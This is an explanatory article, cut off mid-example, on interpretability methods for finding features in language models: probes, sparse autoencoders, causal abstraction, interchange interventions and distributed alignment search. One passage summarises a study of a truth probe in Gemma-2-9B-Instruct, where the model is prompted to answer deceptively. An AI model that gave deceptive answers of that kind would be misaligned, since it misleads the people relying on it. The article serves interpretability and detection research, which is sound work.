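# Causal and unsupervised methods for finding features in a language model's residual stream

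## What is a residual-stream feature, and why look beyond probes and sparse autoencoders?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues by computing many long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of this research studies the residual stream, the vector that carries information from each layer of the network to the next. A feature is a part of this vector that represents a concept, such as the subject of a sentence being plural or a statement being false. The two best-known tools for finding features are probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from the vector, and sparse autoencoders, which break the vector into a sum of learned directions. Both can identify directions that the model never uses. This weakness is the main reason for interest in causal methods, which change the vector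 and observe the effect, and in other unsupervised methods, which look for structure without labels.

### Tokens, layers and states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed treating the vector at each position as a running total. Every part of every layer takes a linear projection of the total, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

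state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is this running total, which at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A state is the stream's value at one layer and one token position on one input, and a site is the layer and position together. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 2,600 states, counting one after each layer. Each state is a list of 2,304 numbers.

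The stream works as a shared memory. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, and layers can write to different subspaces (lines, planes or higher-dimensional flat slices of the space) to keep their information separate. Room is limited because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream.

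An individual coordinate of the stream is no more likely to represent something than any other direction in the space. This is because rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, would leave the model's outputs exactly the same.

### Directions that carry concepts

Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and the model had to record whether a sentence mentions a cat and whether it is happy. The model could add the vector (1, 1) for "cat" and (1, −1) for "happy". A sentence with only the cat then gives the state (1, 1), one that is only happy gives (1, −1), one with both gives (2, 0), and one with neither gives (0, 0). The first coordinate is 1 for either concept alone, and the second is 0 whether both concepts are present or neither is. But (*x* + *y*)/2 is 1 whenever there is a cat and 0 otherwise, and (*x* − *y*)/2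 does the same for happiness. Each concept lies along a diagonal, so a researcher who inspected one coordinate at a time would miss both.

The arrows need not be perpendicular. If "happy" were (2, 1) instead, −*x* + 2*y* would still isolate "cat", and *x* − *y* would isolate "happy". But the arrow that the model adds for "cat", (1, 1), would now differ from the weights that read "cat" back out, (−1, 2). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the same pair of concepts to separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the state is a sum of feature arrows. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to recover each feature. A steering vector, a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the state to change the model's behaviour, is a feature arrow, while a probe's weights are a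 readout. The two are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a change of coordinates affects them differently. If all the states are stretched, the arrows stretch with them and the readout weights shrink.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the two-dimensional picture to real models. In its common form it holds that a state *h* is a sum

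*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + *z*₃*a*₃ + …

where each *a* is a fixed direction and each *z* measures how strongly one feature is present in the text. The features themselves can be complicated, non-linear functions of the text; only the step from feature values to state has to be linear. An early piece of evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims, since some authors mean a constant offset of this sort, others a successful linear readout, and others a subspace of several dimensions. Days of the week, for instance, form a circle that needs a plane.

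"Feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and committed to none. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "a property that people understand", excludes anything a model has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards the third, "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", but conceded that it is slightly circular. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely for any direction, subspace or other part of a state proposed to carry one piece of information.

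The same paper gave the best-known account of how a stream of a few thousand dimensions might hold far more features than that. The researchers trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions in the pentagon overlap, so one active feature makes its neighbours appear slightly active too, but when few features are active at once, this interference does less harm than dropping features would. This packing of more features than dimensions is called superposition. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for much more of it, because the number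 of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues showed that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to store them and read each one out linearly with small error. For a given *k*, doubling the number of features therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions, whereas doubling *k* roughly quadruples the requirement.

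These results show that superposition is possible and that small networks learn it. They don't show how far real language models rely on it, and the 2022 paper calls it "very unclear" what carries over. If real models do rely on it, their features will lie along overlapping directions that don't line up with the coordinates. Checking each coordinate in turn won't find those features, and there are infinitely many other directions to consider, so a search method is needed.

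### What a probe's accuracy shows

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and records the state *h* at one site. The researcher then fits a classifier, usually a linear one with weights *w* and offset *b*, so that the sign of *w*·*h* + *b* predicts the label, and tests it on inputs not used for fitting. The language model's weights stay fixed.

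A probe can reach high accuracy without using anything the model computed, because a flexible classifier can memorise which words carry which label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this in 2019 with control tasks. They gave words random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and subtracted the accuracy on that task from the accuracy on the real one. The difference tended to stay large for linear probes, but often did not for non-linear ones. Even a large difference doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe and the model are trained separately for different goals, and a state can contain a lot of information that no later layer uses.

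*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a probe finding information that the model's answer did not reflect. On trials where the model had output the wrong answer, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right one with 74 percent accuracy, 37 times the chance rate.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tests whether models use the information that can be decoded from them, on a task with a known correct algorithm. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings of brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. They could decode that bracket's position from the attention pattern, and the nesting depth and the distance between matching brackets from the residual stream. Removing the depth directions from the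 stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, even though the depth probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the truth. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link cut it by about 1. The two interventions are not strictly comparable, because one edits the stream and the other edits attention. Further experiments also suggested that depth and distance help steer that attention, so the model may still make some use of them.

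Evidence from a full-sized model is similar but weaker. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on a task where the prompt tells the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's state into directions, then made two rankings of these directions, one by alignment with the probe's weights and the other by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 16 in each ranking had 2 directions in common. Deleting directions that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting directions that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. When the team built the rankings on half the statements and tested on the other half, the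 gap shrank to 12 percent against 8.5 percent. Some of the advantage also came from the selection method, because the second list selects for influence on the answer.

Probes can also fail at sites that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer states changed the count even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a site does not matter.

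### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that takes in a state *h*, computes a long list of activations *z*, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild the state as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as the state has dimensions. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt state. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance. Neither term depends on what the model goes on to do with *h*. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same states, so a good score doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial states mixed from 3,200 known directions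 in 100 dimensions. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. In a toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs allowed too few active features learned jumbled directions, yet reconstructed the data more accurately than an SAE built from the true features.

There is evidence that SAE directions are less arbitrary than this suggests. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if the linear representation hypothesis holds in a suitable form, larger and larger SAEs should recover more and more of the same underlying features, starting with the most common. They then trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with some 4,000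 directions had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 directions. The prediction that common features come first also fits the artificial-data experiment, where almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. But a direction can recur across SAEs because it tracks a stable pattern in the training texts, so the matches do not show whether the model computes with it.

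### Two questions for sorting methods

Methods for finding features differ in whether the researcher must supply labels, a hypothesised algorithm, or only a collection of texts before the search begins. They also differ in whether the evidence for a direction is a pattern in the recorded states or a change in the model's behaviour after someone alters the state. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field along similar lines, but groups labels and hypothesised algorithms together as supervision. Labels specify which concept to look for, while a hypothesised algorithm also specifies what the output should become when the concept's value changes.

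| Method | What the researcher supplies | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Nothing | Pattern: directions along which states vary most |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | Pattern: few directions rebuild each state |
| Probe | Labels | Pattern: a readout predicts the label |
| Distributed alignment search | A hypothesised algorithm | Intervention: swapping a subspace changes the output as predicted |
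| Unsupervised steering vectors | Nothing | Intervention: adding the vector has a large effect |

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of these methods and a close relative of the SAE. *Position* (2025), an essay on the uses of SAEs, notes that PCA is the best solution for a linear autoencoder with a narrow middle layer. PCA favors the directions along which activations vary most across a set of texts, but a direction with little variation may still determine the model's answer.

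Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. The researcher expresses this hypothesis as a high-level causal model, a small graph of variables. For a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet", the graph might have a variable for whether the subject is singular or plural, which determines the verb form. DAS then looks for a subspace that plays the role of that variable. If the subspace is the right one, copying its contents from a run on "The key to the cabinet" into a run on "The keys to the cabinet" should change the verb from "are" to "is". This copying is called an interchange intervention. Unsupervised steering also intervenes but starts without a hypothesis. It searches for vectors that most change the later computation when added to the state, and the researcher then works out what each one does.

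The more a researcher specifies in advance, the easier the result is to interpret, but the less likely it is to reveal something unexpected. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. One group of researchers assumed that the network tracked black and white pieces. A later group found that it tracked "mine" and "theirs", so its description of the board switched every turn. A researcher who starts with the wrong variable may get a middling score and no hint of the right one.

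The table records how each method chooses its directions, but a researcher can choose directions one way and test them another. Tiwari and colleagues did this when they deleted directions that a probe had picked out. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole state into subspaces without labels or a hypothesised algorithm, then copies the contents of one subspace at a time between runs of GPT-2 to see which piece of information moves with it. The strength of the paper's conclusion depends on what such a swap can establish.

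## When does swapping internal states show that a network implements an algorithm?

A network and an algorithm can give the same answers while working in different ways, so matching answers are weak evidence about what happens inside the network. In a stronger test, the researcher changes one step of the algorithm, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks that both give the same new answer. Agreement across many well-chosen inputs is evidence that some part of the network plays the role of that step. The theory behind the test, causal abstraction, grew out of the more general problem of when a coarse description of a system, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, is faithful to a detailed one.

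### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule, or mechanism, for each one. Every variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism computes its value from the values of other variables. Input variables are the exception, because the researcher sets them directly. A high-level causal model for adding two two-digit numbers could look like this, where *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the tens and ones digits of the first number and *b*₁ and *b*₀ are those of the second:

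ones sum: *s* = *a*₀ + *b*₀

carry: *c* = 1 if *s* is at least 10, otherwise 0

last digit: *u* = the final digit of *s*

answer = 10 × (*a*₁ + *b*₁ + *c*) + *u*

For 17 + 25, the ones sum is 12, the carry is 1, the last digit is 2 and the answer is 42. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Setting the carry to 0 leaves the last digit at 2 but changes the answer to 10 × (1 + 2 + 0) + 2 = 32.

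Two causal models can compute the same function and differ only under intervention. Suppose the mechanism for the last digit were *u* = *s* − 10*c* instead. Every ordinary sum would come out the same, but setting the carry to 0 would now make *u* equal to 12 and leave the answer at 42.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the numbers in its input, states and output, and its mechanisms are the computations each layer performs. Intervening on it means overwriting some of those numbers partway through a run. *Causal Abstraction* (2025), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the theory for neural networks. They point out that researchers can read and overwrite every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with brains, weather or economies.

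### One interchange intervention, step by step

In this example, the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. The researcher first works out what the algorithm would output if the source's carry replaced the base's. The source's carry is 0, because 0 + 7 is less than 10. Copying it into the base run changes the carry there from 1 to 0 and the answer from 42 to 32.

Next, the researcher picks the part of the network's state that supposedly holds the carry, perhaps a few dimensions of the residual stream at one layer and one token. The researcher runs the network on 30 + 47 and saves the values in that part. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25, overwrites the same part with the saved values at the chosen layer, and lets the later layers continue as usual. The network passes if its answer is now 32.

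The number 32 is a useful target because it is not the correct answer to either sum. The wrong results are informative as well:

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 32 | The part acts as the carry |
| 42 | The part has no effect, or holds nothing that differs between the two inputs |
| 77 | The part holds everything needed for the source's answer |
| 37 | The part holds the whole ones sum (7), which fixes both the carry and the last digit |

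This example only illustrates the test. Whether language models contain a carry variable is a separate empirical question.

Geiger and colleagues work through an example on a tiny network that sees four shapes, in two pairs, and should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches, then compares the two. The team wrote the network's weights by hand so that four neurons in the first hidden layer depend only on the first pair and four others only on the second. For the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the correct answer is "false". In the source input square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, the second pair matches. Copying the second group of neurons from source to base changes the network's answer to "true". The algorithm also gives "true" when its second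 variable changes from "no match" to "match".

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers run many and report the share that succeed. Geiger and colleagues proposed this measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in 2022. For *N* swaps,

IIA = (1/*N*) × the sum over all swaps of 1[network's answer = high-level model's answer]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers agree after the swap and 0 if they don't. The six swaps below are invented, and in each one the researcher is testing a part of the state that is supposed to hold the carry.

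| Base | Source | Carry, base → source | Predicted answer | Network's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 1 → 0 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | 0 → 1 | 87 | 87 | 1 |
| 26 + 38 | 51 + 13 | 1 → 0 | 54 | 64 | 0 |
| 52 + 31 | 45 + 28 | 0 → 1 | 93 | 83 | 0 |
| 42 + 16 | 21 + 35 | 0 → 0 | 58 | 58 | 1 |
| 19 + 34 | 48 + 27 | 1 → 1 | 53 | 53 | 1 |

Four of the six rows match, so the IIA is 4/6, or about 67 percent. That score is inflated because the base and source have the same carry in the last two rows, so the predicted answer doesn't change. Even if the chosen part of the state had no effect on the answer, the network would still pass those two rows and score 33 percent.

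When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA measures only how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks (2021)*, an early application to language models, avoided this problem by focusing on pairs for which the swap changes the output. It tested BERT, an older Google language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Applying the same filter to the invented table leaves the first four rows and cuts the score to 50 percent.

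Rows where the answer should not change are still useful, because they can show that the chosen part of the state holds more than the carry. Suppose it held the whole ones sum. In the last row, the swap would replace a ones sum of 13 with one of 15. The carry would stay at 1, but the network would answer 55 instead of 53. A test set therefore needs some pairs that should change the answer and some that should not.

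Even a mixed set of pairs can fail to separate two hypotheses, because swapping either of two variables that always change together leads to the same prediction. Suppose every source's ones sum differs from the base's by exactly ten, as with base 17 + 25 (ones sum 12) and source 31 + 41 (ones sum 2). Copying only the carry gives 32, and so does copying the whole ones sum, because the last digit is 2 either way. A part of the state that held the ones sum would score 100 percent as a "carry", however many such pairs were tested. The source 30 + 47 separates the hypotheses, since copying the carry gives 32 and copying the ones sum gives 37. Before running the test, a researcher should list the other variables that the part might hold and include pairs on which copying each variable would give a different answer.

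Researchers can also choose the inputs after seeing the results, which makes a success harder to interpret. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment (2020)*, one of the first papers to use interchange interventions, compared BERT with a short algorithm that has a variable for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "animal". The study tried swaps at 36 locations and kept the most promising one, a state in the third layer. A greedy search then looked for groups of examples within which the swaps behaved as the algorithm predicted. It found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, and in each group many swaps changed BERT's answer. This is consistent with BERT partially implementing the algorithm. But because the search selected examples for their agreement with the algorithm, the groups are evidence only to the extent that they are larger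 than chance would produce.

### From cholesterol to exact transformation

A high IIA is evidence that a general relation holds between two causal models. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives an influential definition of that relation and motivates it with a case where it fails. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials that changed it through diet gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. According to current consensus, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect, and a causal model that contains only the total cannot agree with one that contains both types.

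The definition uses two functions. The state map, τ, takes the values of all the variables in the detailed, low-level model and returns the values of the high-level variables. The intervention map, ω, takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. For deterministic models such as neural networks, the high-level model *H* is an exact transformation of the low-level model *L* if, for every allowed intervention *i*,

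τ(*L* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*)

Under the equation, two ways of getting from a low-level intervention to a high-level result must give the same result. In the addition example, *i* overwrites part of the network's state with numbers saved from 30 + 47. For the left side, the researcher lets the network finish and then translates all of its values into digits, a carry and an answer. For the right side, the researcher translates the intervention into "set the carry to 0" and runs the high-level model. Both should give a carry of 0 and an answer of 32.

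Rubenstein and colleagues also required ω to map at least one low-level intervention to each high-level intervention, and to preserve the relation between an intervention and any larger one that includes it. If one intervention removes a light bulb from a room and another removes that bulb and a second one, the high-level version of the second must include the high-level version of the first. Their original definition covers models with randomness, so it compares probability distributions instead of single outcomes.

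### Constructive abstraction

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued that exact transformation is too permissive because it relates models that differ in important ways. A convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference between the models. Researchers can also choose ω separately from τ, and a suitable ω can hide a mismatch between the interventions that the two models allow. Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions to address these problems. They require that the models match whatever the probabilities are, that τ determine ω, and that the definition account for all the interventions a model makes possible, not only those a researcher has chosen to allow.

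The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, is the one they considered most likely to be useful in practice. It requires τ to work by grouping. The researcher divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, matches each group to one high-level variable, and chooses a function for each group that translates its values into values of that high-level variable. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use for neural networks, the researcher may leave some low-level variables out of the groups. These choices make up the alignment between the two models, and they fix both τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is an exact transformation under τ and ω.

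An intervention must set all the low-level variables that a high-level variable summarizes. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, two advertisements can influence 99 voters, and a high-level model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. The two models match as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. If someone forces the third voter to vote yes, it is unclear which high-level intervention corresponds to this, because fixing one vote does not fix the group's total. Overwriting half of the neurons that hold a carry raises the same problem.

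Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to build any alignment. Marginalisation removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects. Variable merge combines several variables into one. Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value, which is legitimate when those values have the same consequences. For example, if a bird has learned to peck at anything red, a model of its behaviour can merge crimson and scarlet.

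The paper illustrates the operations with a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, using three hidden neurons. The first equals *x*₁ − *x*₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, the second equals *x*₂ − *x*₁ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the third equals *x*₁ + *x*₂. The output is half their sum. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. Marginalisation removes the third neuron, variable merge combines the first two, and value merge reduces the combined variable to whether *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. The final algorithm finds which number is larger and returns it.

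This algorithm gives the right output for every input, and the match holds if all the interventions are on inputs. It fails when the merged variable is swapped. If the base is 3 and 5 and the source is 9 and 1, the first number is larger in the source, so after the swap the algorithm returns the base's first number, 3. In the network, the swap gives the first two neurons the source's values, 8 and 0, while the third keeps the base's sum, 8. The network outputs half the total, which is 8. An algorithm with a variable for the gap between the numbers would have predicted this, because the first two neurons hold the size of the gap, and the network adds it to the sum and halves the result. The value merge discarded the size of the gap, which the rest of the network used.

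### When the variable is spread across neurons

Constructive abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern defined it, matches each high-level variable to its own set of low-level variables, but in a residual stream the same coordinates often carry several concepts. In the earlier two-coordinate example, "cat" adds (1, 1) to the state and "happy" adds (1, −1). Suppose a researcher wants to copy only the value of "cat" from a happy-only sentence (the source) into a cat-only sentence (the base). Since "cat" is 0 in the source, the result should be (0, 0), but no swap of coordinates produces that state. Copying the first coordinate changes nothing, because it is 1 in both states. Copying the second coordinate, or both, gives (1, −1), which removes "cat" but also adds "happy".

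The solution is to change coordinates first. An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses the state, in this case as the pair (*x* + *y*)/2 and (*x* − *y*)/2. In the new coordinates the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1), and the first coordinate is "cat". Copying that coordinate from the source gives (0, 0), which translates back to the state (0, 0). In general, if *A* is the alignment map,

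new state = *A*⁻¹(*A*(base state), with the chosen coordinates copied from *A*(source state))

Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. It required extending the theory, because an ordinary intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, whereas the new state here depends partly on the old one. The 2025 paper therefore allows interventions that transform a mechanism instead of replacing it, but only if they behave like ordinary overwriting in two ways. Changes to different features must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same feature must replace the first. Setting a chosen digit of a number qualifies. Starting from 42, setting the tens digit to 7 and the ones digit to 5 gives 75 in either order, and setting the tens digit again replaces the 7. Flipping a true-or-false value doesn't qualify, because a second flip restores the original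 value.

The paper proves that rewriting a network with an invertible map always gives an exact transformation of it, because the map loses no information. To show that the network implements a particular algorithm, a researcher must also match some of the new coordinates to a high-level variable and find that swapping their values has the predicted effects. Several familiar methods supply a map. Principal component analysis gives a rotation, and a linear probe picks out the directions that its weights span. A sparse autoencoder gives only an approximate map because it doesn't reconstruct the state perfectly. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, rotations should be enough to isolate every feature, and distributed alignment search learns a rotation for this purpose.

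### What experiments test

The definitions cover every intervention on a group of variables, but experiments test only some of these interventions. To apply the definition in full, a researcher would have to say whether each possible vector in the group matched to the carry means 0 or 1, and there is no obvious answer for vectors that the network never produces. Geiger and colleagues assign 0 to any vector the group contains when the network reads a sum without a carry, and 1 to any vector it contains when the sum has a carry. Vectors that don't arise from any input have no meaning, and the test doesn't use them. If two inputs with different carries produce the same vector, the rule breaks down and the group can't be the carry variable.

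Interchange interventions test this input-restricted version of constructive abstraction, which is why they take the new values from source runs and not from arbitrary vectors. The network produces each swapped-in value on some input, although its combination with the rest of the base run may be new.

If a task has few enough inputs, researchers can test every possible swap. The shape network has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two variables, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both variables. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks them all. Exhaustive tests soon become impractical as the number of inputs grows. Adding two numbers between 10 and 99 has 8,100 possible inputs, which give about 66 million pairs of base and source. For language models, researchers test a sample, and the resulting IIA applies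 to inputs like those in the sample.

IIA is also weaker than the equation it approximates. An exact transformation requires all the high-level variables to match after an intervention, but IIA compares only the final answers. In an algorithm with several steps, changing an early variable should also change the variables that depend on it. IIA does not measure whether the corresponding parts of the network changed.

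### Graded faithfulness

Exact transformation either holds or doesn't, and a trained network will rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction (2019)* relaxed the definition. It measured the distance between the two sides of the equation and took the largest value over all interventions. It also showed that, under certain conditions, an approximate abstraction of a detailed model is an exact abstraction of a similar model.

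Geiger and colleagues generalise this into a family of scores. A researcher chooses a measure of how similar two outcomes are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the results, such as the average. One of their examples compares ordinary addition with an algorithm that handles only multiples of ten, so both numbers are rounded down to the nearest ten before adding. For 17 + 25, the algorithm adds 10 and 20 to get 30, while the true answer, 42, rounds down to 40. The algorithm is off by 10 whenever the ones digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Depending on the summary chosen, the same mismatch can be reported as an average error of 4.5, a worst error of 10, or an exact match 55 percent of the time.

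IIA scores each swap as a match or a mismatch and averages the results. Other papers measure how far the swap moves the model's probability for the answer the algorithm predicts, which captures partial effects that IIA misses. The general framework does not specify which score to use. Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and that some safety applications might need a perfect match on a particular set of inputs. Under the framework, an IIA figure means little without a description of the input pairs used to compute it.

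### Other interventions in the same terms

Many other methods change a network's internal values and observe the result, and their names overlap. "Activation patching" usually means an interchange intervention, but some papers use it for other edits. Geiger and colleagues express these methods as tests of different high-level models, which makes it easier to compare what success with each would show.

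In whole-state patching, a researcher copies the entire state at a site from source to base. If the answer always becomes the source's answer, everything that matters for the answer passes through the site. The corresponding high-level model is a chain from the input to the site to the output. In the addition example, this swap would give 77, which would show where the information is at that point in the computation but not whether the carry is separate from the digits.

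Path patching tests a connection between two parts of a network, a sender and a receiver. The researcher runs the base input with the sender's value taken from the source input, holds selected other parts at their base values so the change can't travel through them, and records what the receiver computes. In a second run on the base input, the researcher sets only the receiver to the recorded value. Any change in the output must then have come through the chosen route. In the theory this is a recursive interchange intervention, because the value inserted in the second run comes from a run that itself contained a swap.

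Ablation removes information from part of a network's state, for example by replacing that part with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on a random input. The high-level model that an ablation tests has three variables: the input, the output, and whether the ablation took place. The model behaves like the original network when there is no ablation, and otherwise behaves as the researcher expects once the information is gone, for example by failing to recognise dogs in images. Because it has no variable for the concept "dog" and its values, ablation can show that a network uses the concept, but not how.

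Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a hypothesis about which connections in the network matter and what information they carry. It then replaces the values on all the connections. Those that supposedly don't matter receive values from random inputs, and those that supposedly encode a variable receive values from random inputs on which that variable is the same as on the original input. For example, if some connections encode only the carry digit, then in the run on 17 + 25 they can take their values from 28 + 36, which also has a carry of 1, and the answer should still be 42. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. Scrubbing tests whether the answer stays the same when the hypothesis implies that it should, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether the answer changes as predicted. Scrubbing uses the high-level model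 only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it, so it doesn't establish that high-level and low-level interventions correspond.

Steering with a fixed vector fits the theory if ω maps steering interventions, instead of interchange interventions, to changes in the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues argue that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the network, but that the reverse does not hold. A steering vector can push the state to a value that no input would produce. It might also change the state along a direction where every input has the same value. Swapping that value between runs would do nothing, even if steering along the direction had a large effect. A researcher may therefore be able to control the network with a steering vector without learning anything about how the network normally reaches its answers.

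### A compositional version

Several definitions of causal abstraction exist, and researchers haven't agreed on which suits which situation. One line of work has tried to unify them with category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models (2022)*, a review, traces this approach to work by Rischel in 2020. The most general version so far is by Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They treat an abstraction as a relation between queries, meaning questions one can answer using a model, such as what the sum would be if the carry had a certain value. As before, translating to the high level and then running the high-level query must give the same result as running the low-level query and then translating.

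Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways of pairing low-level and high-level queries. An upward abstraction maps a specific low-level intervention, such as inserting the vector saved from 30 + 47, to its high-level counterpart, "set the carry to 0". A downward abstraction maps the general high-level operation "set the carry" to the part of the network to overwrite. Most papers present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is usually more fundamental.

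Lorenz and Tull's approach also leads to a stricter definition that applies to individual mechanisms. Constructive abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree on the results of interventions. The stricter definition also requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to an identifiable piece of the network's computation. For addition, some piece of the network would have to compute the carry from the network's representation of the ones digits. Lorenz and Tull work out the conditions under which a constructive abstraction meets this standard, but leave open how often typical examples do.

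## How does distributed alignment search find a subspace?

Before running an interchange intervention, a researcher has to choose which part of the network to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds this part by starting with an arbitrary subspace and adjusting it by gradient descent until swapping its contents changes the output as the high-level causal model predicts.

### The search that DAS replaced

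In earlier work, researchers picked candidate locations by hand. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* notes that any location in BERT might hold the variable of interest and that testing them all would be intractable. It tested only the states above the words that the variable concerned and above two special marker tokens, and it swapped each state whole. Even so, testing one location on 1,000 examples took a million swaps.

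Testing every possible group of neurons within a state is far slower than DAS. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DAS, compares the two. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, so testing them all at roughly one second each would take 19 years. Testing every group of 32 neurons from the 768 in a BERT state would take an estimated 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. DAS took about 8 minutes on the small layer and 18 minutes on BERT.

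Even an exhaustive search over neurons can miss a variable that the network represents. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 1 for true or 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons are

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

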